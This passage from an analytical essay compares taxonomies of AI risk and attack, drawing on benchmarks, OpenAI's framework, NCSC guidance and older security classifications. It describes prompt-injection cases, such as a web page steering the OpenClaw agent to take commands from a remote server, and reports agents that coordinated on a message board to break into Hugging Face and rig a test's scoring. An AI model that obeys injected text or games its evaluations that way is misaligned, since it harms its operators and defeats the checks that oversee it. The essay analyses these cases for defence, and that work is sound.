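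Microsoft's red team found that indirect prompt injection was one of the most frequent failures in the deployed agents it attacked. If ordinary defences stopped most injections, skilled attackers should have found them harder to carry out. These results therefore make it more likely that few criminals are attempting injections or that successful attacks go unreported, although the red team is probably more persistent than most criminals.

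A narrower version of OWASP's explanation fits these results better. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and the 2026 edition advises developers to assume that models will be fooled and to limit what those models can reach. With those limits in place, an injection might fool the model without causing enough damage for anyone to report. A company could check this by counting how often an agent attempted a forbidden action after reading outside content and was blocked by the surrounding system. A high count would mean that injection is common and that permissions, more than filters, are preventing the damage.

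Some evidence also suggests that companies seldom publish harms of any kind. Jaworski and Sutton studied 9,821 annual reports covering more than six years. Only seven disclosed a specific harm that AI had caused, though 643 of the reports from 2025 alone mentioned AI risk. Companies don't normally announce security incidents in annual reports, so this only weakly supports the idea that attacks go unreported. But it does suggest that a lack of attacks in public records is poor evidence that defences are working.

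### Categories built from incidents

Some researchers derive their categories from the incidents themselves. Li and colleagues, in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025), analysed 499 publicly reported failures. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, they sorted them by the type of harm, how it happened and who experienced it. A 2024 report from MITRE used 135 incidents involving chatbots in a similar way. Categories derived this way are each based on at least one real case, but they can't include a failure that nobody has reported yet.

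La Malfa and colleagues' study happens to test how well Li and colleagues' categories fit a newer kind of system. Li and colleagues wrote the categories for generative AI in general, but the 26 workers applied them to agents and found a suitable one for at least 125 of the 130 cases. La Malfa and colleagues' newer taxonomy, designed for agents, covered only one or two more. The workers rated it slightly easier to use, at 5.75 out of 7 compared with 5.46. One financial analyst said the older category "Financial & Business" captured lost productivity only indirectly.

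So the update made a small difference to coverage and a modest one to convenience. However, the test somewhat favored the older categories, because many of its cases came from a language model that had probably learned about AI risks from the same sort of literature that earlier taxonomies drew on. Failures that nobody expected would have been a harder test. A second language model rated the generated scenarios 1.8 out of 5 for originality on average, although workers who rated a sample gave 3.0.

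Imagined and reported cases also fill different categories. Among the scenarios that GPT-4o-mini generated, 21.3% concerned workers who gradually lose their skills or stop checking what an agent produces. La Malfa and colleagues point out that incident databases are likely to miss these problems because they develop slowly and may never cause a visible accident. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category that is in the taxonomy only because La Malfa and colleagues had added real incidents.

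The MIT team has begun to bring such sources together. Its incident tracker sorts reported incidents into the same domains as the Repository, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator* presents a tool that displays risks, incidents and governance documents side by side for each subdomain. Users can see where a risk has many warnings but few reported incidents, or the reverse, though they can't tell why from the tool alone. A subdomain with many warnings and no reported incidents might cover a danger that hasn't arrived, one that companies have contained, or one that harms people too slowly for anyone to report it.

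## How categories direct research and defence

A taxonomy changes how people build and test AI systems only when someone uses its categories. The categories can serve as the labels of a filter, the sections of a benchmark, a checklist for a red team or an auditor, or the scope of a law or a company's safety rules.

*Vernacularizing Taxonomies of Harm is Essential for Operationalizing Holistic AI Safety* (Kennedy and Vargas Campos, 2024) describes how including a harm in a taxonomy leads to work on it. If hate speech is listed, a developer can measure how often a model produces it, assess how much harm those outputs would probably do, and monitor whether they become rarer. A harm that isn't listed may not be measured, assessed or monitored.

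Categories affect filters most directly. Sangfor's guardrail, for example, missed most requests for help with gambling until Ming and colleagues retrained it to cover that harm. In benchmarks, the categories determine which prompts people write, so when MLCommons merged elections into a broader category, elections got a smaller share of the test. Microsoft tells red teamers to treat the seven categories it added in 2026 as mandatory. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to assess four named risks, regardless of their own views on those risks.

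A general list can also misdirect work in a particular setting. Kennedy and Vargas Campos give the example of schools, where teachers legitimately share sensitive information about pupils with parents and other staff, and pupils need room to make mistakes without lasting exposure. A privacy test written for the general public could therefore flag an ordinary message to a parent and miss a tool that shows a pupil's errors to the class. Kennedy and Vargas Campos want the people in each sector to rework the categories. Their argument rests on legal anthropology and an analysis of education, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between schools using general and adapted lists would be.

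### Six benchmarks and 24 cells

Iyer and colleagues used their matrix of four targets and six techniques to check which attacks the public benchmarks test. They matched each attack method in a benchmark to a leaf of their taxonomy and looked up that leaf's cell. Attacks in agent benchmarks often have no individual names, so the researchers classified these by how the attack arrives and what the attacker wants.

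Iyer and colleagues started with three benchmarks from 2024. HarmBench uses 18 attack methods to try to elicit 510 harmful behaviours. InjecAgent has 1,054 cases of indirect prompt injection against agents with tools, and AgentDojo has 629 in simulated settings such as email and banking. Together, the three cover at most six of the 24 cells. HarmBench covers four, all of them ways of bypassing safety training, and two of these only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover hijacking and information theft through indirect injection. They write that the three benchmarks share no cell, but their table puts InjecAgent and AgentDojo in the same two. AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT add no new cells.

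None of the six includes tests of service disruption, although published attacks of this kind can be severe. One cut a model service to 1% of its normal capacity with five requests a minute. Another used three fixed phrases to triple the error rate of reasoning models.

The figure of six in 24, or 25%, gives every cell equal weight, though cells contain from zero to 125 leaves. Measured by leaves, the benchmarks cover about 80% of the taxonomy, or 55% without the two cells that HarmBench covers only partly. Iyer and colleagues prefer to count cells because a cell can have few leaves when researchers have neglected it. That is a good objection to counting leaves, but counting cells is no better as a measure of danger, and one of the six covered cells has no leaves. The absence of any test for service disruption is a firmer result than any of these percentages because it doesn't depend on how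 the cells are weighted.

OWASP's first edition included denial of service in August 2023, shortly before the three main benchmarks appeared, so the lack of such a category doesn't explain this gap. A more likely reason is that service disruption is awkward to measure. A benchmark for it would have to record the text generated, time and cost of each request, and specify how many requests the attacker can send and how much load the service can bear. Most existing benchmarks only judge whether a reply or an action is harmful. The six benchmarks also leave out attacks on a model's internal workings, which often require access that prompt-based tests can't provide. Coverage of service disruption may already be improving, since Iyer and colleagues cite a paper that wasn't among the six, BenchOverflow (2026), on measuring excessive output from models.

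### Forty agent benchmarks and ten risks

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. It assigns each benchmark to one or more of ten risk categories, based on what the benchmark mainly tests.

| Risk category | Benchmarks that mainly test it |
|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 9 |
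| Memory and state | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | 6 |
| Privacy and data | 6 |
| Indirect prompt injection | 5 |
| Tool misuse and unsafe actions | 5 |
| Direct misuse | 4 |
| Goal misalignment | 4 |
| Environment and ecosystem | 3 |
| Robustness and reliability | 0 |

Robustness covers agents that act on invented information, small errors that grow over a long task, and requests that an agent handles safely in one wording but not in another. Seven benchmarks touch on it, but none is mainly about it. This gap may partly result from how Li and colleagues drew their categories. They mention invented tool inputs under robustness but also list wrong inputs caused by hallucination under tool misuse, so a benchmark of such errors could count for tool misuse alone. One author originally assigned the benchmarks to categories, and the language models that reviewed the assignments could see the existing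 labels, so nobody has checked them independently.

A category can also have many benchmarks that cover only a few kinds of failure. The six benchmarks devoted to memory all test attacks, such as planting false material for an agent to retrieve later. None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction, such as a rule to ask before acting, when it summarises a long session to save space. This failure requires no attacker, and Li and colleagues cite a real case of it. Someone who saw seven benchmarks next to "memory and state" might assume that researchers had tested the subject thoroughly and work on something else.

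Li and colleagues also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether agents carry out harmful requests, ODCV-Bench tests whether they break rules to meet a performance target, and AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test indirect prompt injection. The four rankings agreed less than unrelated rankings would on average. Their Kendall's W was 0.10, where identical rankings give 1 and four unrelated rankings average about 0.25. Grok 4.20 had the worst scores on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the best on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ODCV-Bench, but injections succeeded against it 100% of the time on AgentDojo.

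Some disagreement between benchmarks is unsurprising, because a model can be good at refusing to help criminals and bad at ignoring hidden instructions. Ten of the twelve models also scored zero on InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them. Comparing two benchmarks for the same category, indirect prompt injection, is more informative. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all had an attack success rate of 100% on AgentDojo and 0% on InjecAgent. A company that used only one of these benchmarks could therefore conclude that the models were defenceless or safe, depending on which it picked.

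However, the AgentDojo scores need checking before anyone relies on this. Li and colleagues calculated them by subtracting a "security" score from 1. If that score recorded successful attacks instead of failed ones, the AgentDojo ranking would be reversed. The corrected ranking would agree fairly well with ODCV-Bench, and Grok would be the least safe model on three of the four benchmarks. Li and colleagues consider the results genuine because models ranked similarly across most of AgentDojo's simulated settings, but a reversed score would be just as consistent. Such an error is unproven, though it would explain the surprising result.

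### OpenAI's framework checked against 24 risks

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, used a taxonomy as a checklist to audit the framework that OpenAI published in April 2025. They looked in it for each of the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which Saeri had helped to create. They found that OpenAI prioritises evaluating some of the risks in three subdomains and researching some in another three. OpenAI is free to evaluate the other 18, which include discrimination, privacy and fraud, but the framework does not prioritise them.

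The count is a poor measure of how much danger the framework addresses, because it gives the subdomain that includes engineered pandemics the same weight as the one that includes the declining value of human work. It also omits gaps within the subdomains that OpenAI covers. For example, the subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons includes autonomous weapons and high-yield explosives, but the framework doesn't require evaluations of either.

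Coggins and colleagues also examined how strongly the text binds OpenAI to act. They used a method from affordance theory, the study of which actions an object makes possible. The method classifies provisions by whether they request, demand, encourage, discourage, refuse or merely allow an action. Only demands and refusals cannot be bypassed. They found requests for evaluations and safeguards but no demands. OpenAI's chief executive appoints the members of the group that recommends safeguards, decides on its resources, and can reject its advice or act without it. The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions, but Coggins and colleagues count this provision as another request.

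Part of this result was inevitable given their standard. They stress that the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file", and by that test no voluntary policy could demand anything. They also read OpenAI's removal of the "low" and "medium" risk levels as encouragement to release models with medium capabilities. That seems too strong, since OpenAI said those levels had played no part in its decisions, and it already allowed the release of such models. Their account of who can overrule whom is more useful, because it shows that listing a risk doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it.

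OpenAI says in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it keeps the scope narrow to give the most severe risks attention in proportion to their size. It tracks only risks that meet five criteria. It removed persuasion based on these criteria, and considers it a problem that mostly needs solutions across society. It moved nuclear weapons to its research list because much of the necessary knowledge is classified, so the company can't fully study the risk, and because materials and equipment are major obstacles for anyone trying to build a weapon.

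OpenAI still tests for some risks that its framework doesn't track. Coggins and colleagues note that the company tested its o3 and o4-mini models for bias, hallucination and jailbreaks. But these risks have no threshold that triggers specified safeguards.

Critics object to the criteria. Coggins and colleagues argue that a harm can be severe without being measurable, new or sudden. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, sees some sense in leaving out harms that people can fix later, but doubts that persuasion is one of them, because people might be persuaded not to fix it. He also objects that the framework covers only named and measurable threats. The measurability requirement can keep a category off the list for a long time, because OpenAI won't track a risk without a good test and has less reason to develop a test for a risk it doesn't track. The company's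 research categories are meant to break this circle by directing funding to work on threats that don't yet qualify.

Listing cybersecurity as a category has had practical consequences. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 framework, the company had to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But the category wasn't the only reason for the changes that year. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, OpenAI cited both early evidence about Astra and its agents' compromise of Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the new monitoring added about 20% in computing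 overhead and that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI would probably have responded to the Hugging Face incident whatever categories it had listed.

A legal list of risks has also changed what OpenAI covers. The company wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian law and the EU Code. It covers the Code's four risks, including harmful manipulation, which overlaps heavily with the persuasion category that OpenAI had dropped. The document defines three capability tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than tests beforehand. The legal requirements quickly led OpenAI to add the category and commit to assessing the risk, but they did not provide an accepted way to measure it.

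### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

A category's name can suggest a remedy, and sometimes the wrong one. The term "prompt injection", which dates from 2022, suggests a comparison with SQL injection. SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a command into an ordinary field on a web page, such as a search box, and the database runs it.

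In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, in which they fix the command in advance and send the user's text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the email as data or train the model to give it less weight, but these measures only make an attack less likely to succeed. David C thinks there may never be a complete fix.

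A developer who expects a complete fix may buy a product that promises one and then give the model access to everything. David C suggests instead treating the model as a "confused deputy", an old software problem that Microsoft likened one of its agent categories to. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but he considers language models "inherently confusable", so the defence has to limit the damage a confused model can do. He recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its permissions should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, the assistant in the salary example would have lost access to the firm's files when it opened the outsider's email. He also advises companies to log failed tool calls, which can reveal an attacker who is still refining an attack, and to avoid using a language model where they can't accept the remaining risk. He has little faith in blocking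 known phrases, because attackers can reword them endlessly.

There is still a case for keeping the comparison. David C grants that both attacks get a system to treat data as instructions, which is the first thing a newcomer needs to understand. The history of SQL injection is also a useful warning, because the attack was described in the 1990s but peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) reports that the NCSC had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". Parameterised queries worked because programmers changed how they built their systems instead of trying to recognise every malicious input, and David C now recommends something close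 to this for AI. The comparison is misleading mainly about whether a complete fix exists, and a sentence of explanation can correct that.

It is less clear how often the name "prompt injection" leads anyone to build the wrong defence. David C's evidence is that many of the security professionals he talks to misunderstand the problem. Researchers could test the name's effect by giving two groups of developers the same vulnerable system, calling the problem "prompt injection" for one group and "confusable deputy" for the other, and comparing the defences they design.

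### Do lists direct attention or follow it?

Existing concerns can also shape the lists. OWASP ranks risks mostly by practitioners' votes, so the risks that already worry practitioners are likely to rank highly. Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024), in *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, write that existing taxonomies tend to reflect their creators' goals and biases and quickly go out of date.

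Abercrombie and colleagues based their taxonomy partly on a repository of more than 1,500 incidents and issues. They began it partly because new harms, including those of generative AI, had made the repository hard to manage under its old categories. Starting from real cases makes a taxonomy depend less on its authors' interests, but this one depends more on what other people chose to report, because the repository draws on media, research and legal reports.

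Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy similarly depends on published research. Subjects with more papers tend to have more leaves, which is why the benchmarks look so much better when measured by leaves than by cells. If a funder judged importance by the number of leaves, the money would go to subjects that researchers already favoured. Researchers would then publish more papers on those subjects, which would have more leaves in the next edition. Because research attention and the list would shape each other in this way, a simple correlation between them can't establish which came first.

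Dates can help show whether a taxonomy directs research or follows it. If papers and grants on a subject increase only after a taxonomy lists it, the taxonomy may have caused the increase, but if they increase beforehand, the taxonomy was probably following the research. Something else could also cause both. Eight of the nine multi-agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues found date from 2025 or 2026, around the time Microsoft and OWASP published their first agent taxonomies. Companies were also deploying many more agents then, and researchers were publishing more agent benchmarks of almost every kind, so the taxonomies might have had no effect.

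Neither benchmark analysis measures the effect of a list. Iyer and colleagues come closest, because they record the share of attacks aimed at each target in every half-year. They don't compare these shares with the dates when any list added a category, though the records they released would allow that comparison. Their data also cover only publications, not funding.

A stronger test would compare risks that narrowly made a list with those that narrowly missed it. OWASP's ranked list has ten places, so the risks ranked tenth and eleventh probably had similar support among practitioners. If papers, products and grants then grew much faster for the tenth, the list would be the most likely reason. Researchers would need the scores of the risks that missed the list. Each edition provides only one such pair, so they would also have to combine many editions and similar lists to draw a reliable conclusion.

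OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of risk categories in April 2025 but kept cybersecurity, so researchers could also compare how many tests it published on each subject before and after that date. If only persuasion tests declined, the list might have directed the work, or OpenAI might have already lost interest in persuasion and changed the list to match. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to know when OpenAI moved its staff and money as well as when it published the new framework.

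## What makes a classification last

Computer security researchers faced this question in the 1990s. Teams that responded to break-ins couldn't combine or compare their reports because each team used its own terms. Howard and Longstaff (1998) tried to give them a shared vocabulary in *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents*. They built it mainly from theory and refined it by classifying incidents reported between 1989 and 1997 to CERT/CC, a US response centre.

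### Six criteria from the 1990s

Howard and Longstaff judged taxonomies by six criteria, which they took from a 1994 book. Categories should be mutually exclusive, exhaustive, unambiguous, repeatable (a case gets the same label whoever sorts it), accepted and useful. They didn't expect any taxonomy to meet all six, because a taxonomy only approximates reality and the data on security incidents are often vague.

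The six criteria don't include durability, and meeting them doesn't guarantee it. A careful taxonomy of attacks on fax machines could have met all six in 1998 and have almost no use today. But repeatability matters for studying change. If two people disagree about one case in four, a category can appear to grow simply because a different person is classifying the cases.

The criteria also conflict, as Howard and Longstaff found when they reviewed earlier schemes. One was a list of 24 terms, from wiretapping to logic bombs. The terms overlapped, since a virus can contain a logic bomb, and a complete list would have been too long to use. Another scheme had only three categories, for corrupted information, leaked information and denial of service. Most attacks fitted one of the three, but knowing which one gave little information about the attack. A third scheme had eight categories drawn from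 real cases. These covered actual attacks well but had no obvious logic, so people found them hard to remember. MITRE's long catalogue of AI attacks and the MIT repository's seven broad domains involve much the same trade-off.

Howard and Longstaff's solution was to describe an incident as a sequence. An attacker uses a tool to exploit a vulnerability, acts on a target, gets an unauthorised result and so serves some objective. Each step has a short list of categories, and people can keep their own more specific terms underneath. The theft of the salary file fits this sequence fairly easily, with disclosure of information as the result. But one type of tool is the "autonomous agent", which in 1998 meant a virus or a worm, so a crosswalk that matched it by name to the agents of 2026 would be wrong.

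Russell (2002), in a post to a security mailing list headed *Re: Taxonomies*, complained that the scheme accumulated attributes without giving people decision trees or a repeatable method for choosing between them. That is one person's opinion, but repeatability was one of Howard and Longstaff's own criteria.

Lindqvist and Jonsson (1997), in *How to systematically classify computer security intrusions*, separated an intrusion's technique from its result. They took the viewpoint of a system's owner and tested whether their scheme was practical on data from a realistic intrusion experiment. They sorted results by whether the intruder had violated confidentiality, integrity or availability. Those three properties still organise much of computer security, and Microsoft used them in 2025 to define security failures in agents.

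Some practitioners settled for less precision. Trusted Introducer's *Incident Classification Taxonomy*, written for security response teams, strongly advises using only the main categories when exchanging information. It keeps the former subcategories as examples, because organisations that used them as categories would confuse one another. It also allows an incident to belong to several categories, giving up mutual exclusivity to make the scheme easier to use.

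### One flaw in several classes

In *A Critical Analysis of Vulnerability Taxonomies*, Bishop and Bailey (1996) wanted a taxonomy of software flaws to work like the classification of animals, where each species has exactly one place, so that people could count the known flaws of each kind and direct their efforts accordingly. They tried three existing schemes on two well-known Unix flaws and found that each flaw could go in more than one class under all three.

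The class depended on the level at which someone described the flaw. One of the two flaws was in fingerd, a small program that answered questions about a computer's users. It copied each question into a fixed amount of memory without checking the length, so an attacker could send a long one that overflowed into neighbouring memory and made the computer run the attacker's code. The flaw can correctly be described as a missing input check in the program or as the operating system's failure to stop the computer from running data as code. The first description suggests adding the check to fingerd. The second suggests changing the operating system to block code from running in that part of memory, which also protects programs whose flaws nobody has found.

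Prompt injection has the same ambiguity. At the level of the model, the salary file leaked because the model couldn't distinguish its operator's instructions from a stranger's. At the level of the application, it leaked because the assistant could send files without approval. This difference in levels explains some disagreements between AI taxonomies better than careless definitions do. If experts classify an attack differently because they are describing it at different levels, better definitions of the categories won't make them agree, so the taxonomy has to specify a level.

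The level at which a category is defined also affects how long it lasts. If a future model could reliably separate instructions from data, a category defined by that confusion would no longer apply to it. A category for missing approval would still apply, because people could give the model too much authority.

Bishop (1999), in *Vulnerabilities Analysis*, tried to avoid choosing a single class by breaking each vulnerability into small "primitive conditions". He hypothesized that developers could prevent vulnerabilities, including unknown ones, by ensuring that these conditions didn't hold. For the fingerd flaw, the conditions would include accepting input of any length and allowing the computer to run that input.

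The programmer Simon Willison did something similar for agents in 2025. His "lethal trifecta" consists of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An assistant with all three can leak a salary file, and removing any one of them prevents that kind of theft. None of the conditions depends on a particular trick, so the analysis doesn't need updating when attackers find new wording. But the trifecta covers only data theft. An agent can delete a database without being able to send information out, so developers would need another set of conditions for that failure. Removing a condition can also leave an agent with little use, as with an email assistant that can't read messages from outsiders.

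### Three axes from 2006 and an agent attack from 2026

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks on machine learning along three axes, using the example of a system that learns to detect network intrusions. Each axis has two main values, which gives eight classes. The classification is now old enough to test on a system that Barreno and colleagues couldn't have had in mind.

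The test case is the attack on the OpenClaw agent that the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated in early 2026. Instructions on a web page made the agent follow further commands from a remote server.

| Axis | Values in 2006 | Value for the OpenClaw attack | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | Causative attacks alter training through the training data; exploratory attacks don't | Exploratory | The attack changes later behaviour without any training |
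| Specificity | Targeted attacks aim at one case or a few; indiscriminate attacks aim at a broad class | Indiscriminate, if the page waits for any agent that visits | The attacker may accept any victim but want one particular action |
| Security violation | Integrity attacks get hostile input accepted as normal; availability attacks cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable | Integrity | The label leaves out what the attacker does after taking control |

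The axes still capture two important features of the attack. It works because a system accepts hostile input as legitimate, and it doesn't require access to training data. Barreno and colleagues would have recognised both in an attack on a spam filter.

The influence axis fits less well. In 2006, it separated causative attacks, which change what a system has learned, from attacks that exploit a finished system. An attack on an agent's memory falls between the two. If the web page also left an instruction in memory, the model would be unchanged, but the agent could behave differently for weeks, much as if someone had tampered with its training. The 2006 paper warns that gradual attacks on systems that keep learning while in use may be hard to detect. That warning applies well to poisoned memory, although poisoning memory isn't strictly a causative attack.

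The security axis has a bigger gap. Barreno and colleagues use "attack" for an action against the learning system and "intrusion" for an action against the computer it protects. A spam filter's mistake lets through a message that does harm later, if someone acts on it, whereas an agent that makes a similar mistake may carry out the harmful action immediately. The 2006 categories don't cover that action or the theft of private data. A later version of the taxonomy, by some of the same researchers, added privacy as a third kind of violation.

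Definitions on the other axes also changed while their names stayed the same. In 2006, an exploratory attack meant one that tried to discover information about the learner, for example by probing it. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines exploratory attacks as those that exploit a classifier's mistakes without affecting its training. The OpenClaw attack fits the 2010 definition much better, since the web page wasn't designed to discover anything about the model. The 2010 paper also limits its analysis to systems that sort inputs into two classes, harmful and benign, so an agent is well outside its scope.

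The advice for each category has held up less well than the categories themselves. For indiscriminate, exploratory attacks on integrity, Barreno and colleagues suggested hiding information about the learner from the attacker, in a discussion of defences they described as speculative. Secrecy may still help a little, since Microsoft's red team found it easier to attack an agent when it knew the details of the agent's tools. But secrecy wouldn't stop an agent from following instructions on a web page, and the suggestions don't include limiting the agent's permissions, the defence that matters most here. The OpenClaw attack has the same label as misspelling words to get past a spam filter, so a developer who knew only the label would have no reason to treat the two differently.

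### Splitting an established category

Even a category that has lasted can turn out to be too coarse. Defense Evasion had been a category in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions, for about a decade when MITRE split it into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. Stealth covers intruders who hide from a company's defences, for example by disguising a program as a routine update, while Defense Impairment covers those who damage the defences, for example by switching off antivirus software. The company might notice the damage because the software stops reporting.

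The old category hadn't become wrong, and intruders had been doing both things for decades. So a category's age doesn't prove that it divides the subject well. It may have lasted only because nobody has yet thought changing it was worth the trouble.

To reduce the disruption, MITRE explained its reasons in March, before the release, and published guidance on moving to the new categories. It also released one list of changes for people to read and another for software. It linked each revoked technique to its replacement, so a program can automatically convert old records of "Default Credentials."

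When a category is split, updating old reports is harder to automate. If a company's old report lists only "Defense Evasion", someone has to find out what the intruder did before choosing between the new categories. If the report also includes the technique, a program can usually look up where that technique now belongs. Teams that follow Trusted Introducer's advice and exchange only broad categories should therefore record the narrow ones internally. Narrow labels may change more often, but they make the broad ones much easier to revise.

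### When institutions keep a category alive

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classifications of diseases, nursing work and race in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). An ideal classification, they wrote, has consistent principles, mutually exclusive categories and complete coverage. No working system they had examined met these requirements, and they doubted that any could, but many of the systems had lasted for decades.

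They argue that a successful classification becomes infrastructure. Forms, laws, software, budgets and training come to depend on its categories, so changing a category means changing them too. The International Classification of Diseases, for example, began in the 1890s as a list of causes of death. Statisticians want its categories to stay the same so they can compare death rates over time, while doctors want them to follow current medicine. The classification has lasted both because it is useful and because it is hard to replace.

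A classification can also last when it is badly wrong. Bowker and Star describe how South Africa's apartheid government assigned every resident to a racial category, which determined where people could live and work. Officials applied the categories inconsistently and sometimes classified members of one family as different races. The system survived for four decades because the state enforced it and had made so much else depend on it.

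Products and rules are starting to depend on AI taxonomies. NIST added identifiers partly so that companies could build products to check compliance, and the EU's Code of Practice requires its signatories to assess four named risks. If those categories are unchanged in 2032, the reason may be that auditors, contracts and software rely on them, so their survival alone wouldn't show that they still fit the failures they describe.

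Better evidence would come from people with no stake in the old categories. If several groups sorted the same new cases without seeing an existing list and produced similar categories, that would suggest the categories fit. The 44 classifications of prompt attacks are a weak version of this test, because their authors read one another's work. Role play and encoding recurred in many of them, although no law or product required either category. Another sign of poor fit is that people work around a category, for example by adding private labels or putting unrelated cases under the nearest heading.

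Dependence isn't always a reason to distrust a category. Jaworski and Sutton, for example, needed fixed categories to track companies' concerns over time. A slightly outdated category that everyone uses can be better for measuring trends than an accurate one that changes every year. For choosing defences, the accurate category is usually better, even if it keeps changing.

### Reward hacking from 2016 to 2026

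Some terms have lasted without much institutional support. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) popularised "reward hacking", one of five problems it described. Reward hacking happens when a system finds an easy way to score well on its designer's measure of success that defeats the designer's purpose. In the paper's example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess closes its eyes.

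This definition describes a relation between a goal and the measure that stands in for it. It isn't specific to robots, language models or any training method, so it can apply to any system that people judge by an imperfect measure.

In 2026, Cisco applied the term to a group of agents rather than a lone robot. The agents had coordinated through a message board and broken into Hugging Face's systems, many of them to influence how a test was scored.

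The 2016 definition covers the attempt to influence the scoring, because a higher score gained that way wouldn't have meant better work. It doesn't cover the coordination, because Amodei and colleagues were writing mainly about how one system responds to its own objective, and these agents also responded to one another. A developer who treated the case only as a flaw in the test's scoring would overlook the message board. Cisco also filed the case under excessive agency, so it evidently didn't think reward hacking described everything that went wrong.

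The meaning of "reward" has also changed. In 2016, it usually meant a number that a system learned to maximise during training. An agent deployed in 2026 may receive no such number, and its "reward" may be a passed test or a user's approval. In the terms that Meroño-Peñuela and colleagues use for web vocabularies, the gap between goal and measure is the rigid property, and the training signal is a non-rigid property that has disappeared.

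So the term has survived partly because its meaning has broadened. A fairly simple way to judge whether it is now too broad is to check whether the old advice still works. Amodei and colleagues suggested tripwires, which are loopholes that developers plant and monitor to see whether a system uses them. Developers can plant tripwires for a group of agents as well as for a robot. Amodei and colleagues also suggested capping the size of the reward, which has no obvious equivalent for an agent trying to get its work accepted. Some of the old advice still applies, but developers also need to monitor what agents tell one another.

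### Why "plugin" didn't last

OWASP's entry for insecure plugins was named after a product feature and disappeared after one edition. Much of its subject moved to the entry for Excessive Agency, which means that a model has more power than its task requires. That definition applies equally to plugins, tools and whatever replaces them. The danger remains, because agents still use badly secured add-ons, and OWASP could have kept the original entry by changing "plugin" to "tool", as MITRE did with its equivalent.

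A category named after a technology can be expected to last about as long as the technology does. "SQL injection" has remained a useful term since the 1990s because people still use SQL. It also points to a precise remedy, which a broader term such as "injection" wouldn't. Chatbot plugins were a product feature in a young market, and they disappeared. It is too early to say whether the Model Context Protocol, which appears in one of Microsoft's 2026 categories, will last as SQL has.

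The comparison between reward hacking and plugins is also selective, because one is a famous success and the other a known failure. A fairer test would take every category from a set of old lists, have people who don't know which ones lasted label each as a relation or a component, and then compare how many of each kind survived. It could start with the other problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. All five problems in the paper have abstract names, but "safe exploration", which concerns systems that cause damage while trying things out, has become a much less common heading than reward hacking. An abstract definition seems to help a category last, but doesn't ensure that people keep using it.

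### Separate axes for causes and harms

Several proposals would replace a single list of categories with separate descriptions of each case's causes and harms. Gipiškis and colleagues call the categories in their catalogue an aid to searching, not a taxonomy. In an appendix, they propose one taxonomy for harms and another for the dimensions of risk sources. With this design, a new technique for stealing data requires a new category of cause but not of harm, so old and new records of the harm remain comparable.

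*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* goes further, with seven dimensions. They cover whether the harm is intentional, whether it comes from ability or failure, whether humans or AI systems cause it, whether one agent or several are involved, how direct the causal link is, whether the effects reach outsiders, and whether they are first-order or second-order. Six dimensions have two values and one has three, which gives 192 combinations. Most will have few or no recorded cases, so people can't learn much from them.

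More axes also mean more chances to disagree. If two people choose the same value 95% of the time on each axis, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all seven values only about 70% of the time. The paper's examples suggest that some choices are difficult. It gives chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons an "internalized" reach, meaning that the consequences mostly stay with those directly involved. Another reader could easily choose "externalized", since the expected harm is mass injury and death.

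The greater drawback is the loss of specific advice. The paper lists measures for managing risk under most values, such as checks on customers' identities for intentional misuse. But for three of the seven values that describe these weapons (single agent, internalized and first-order), it only refers readers to the measures listed elsewhere. It therefore adds scenarios that trace the steps from a dangerous ability in a model to the final harm, to find places where someone could intervene. This is sensible, but the scenarios depend on particular systems and weapons, so they will need revising much sooner than the dimensions.

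### Defining a failure by the property it violates

Confidentiality, integrity and availability have remained useful categories through several generations of computers because they describe what an owner wants from a system. Such categories don't need a new entry for each new method of attack, and the same is true of detectors that recognise a jailbreak by its effect.

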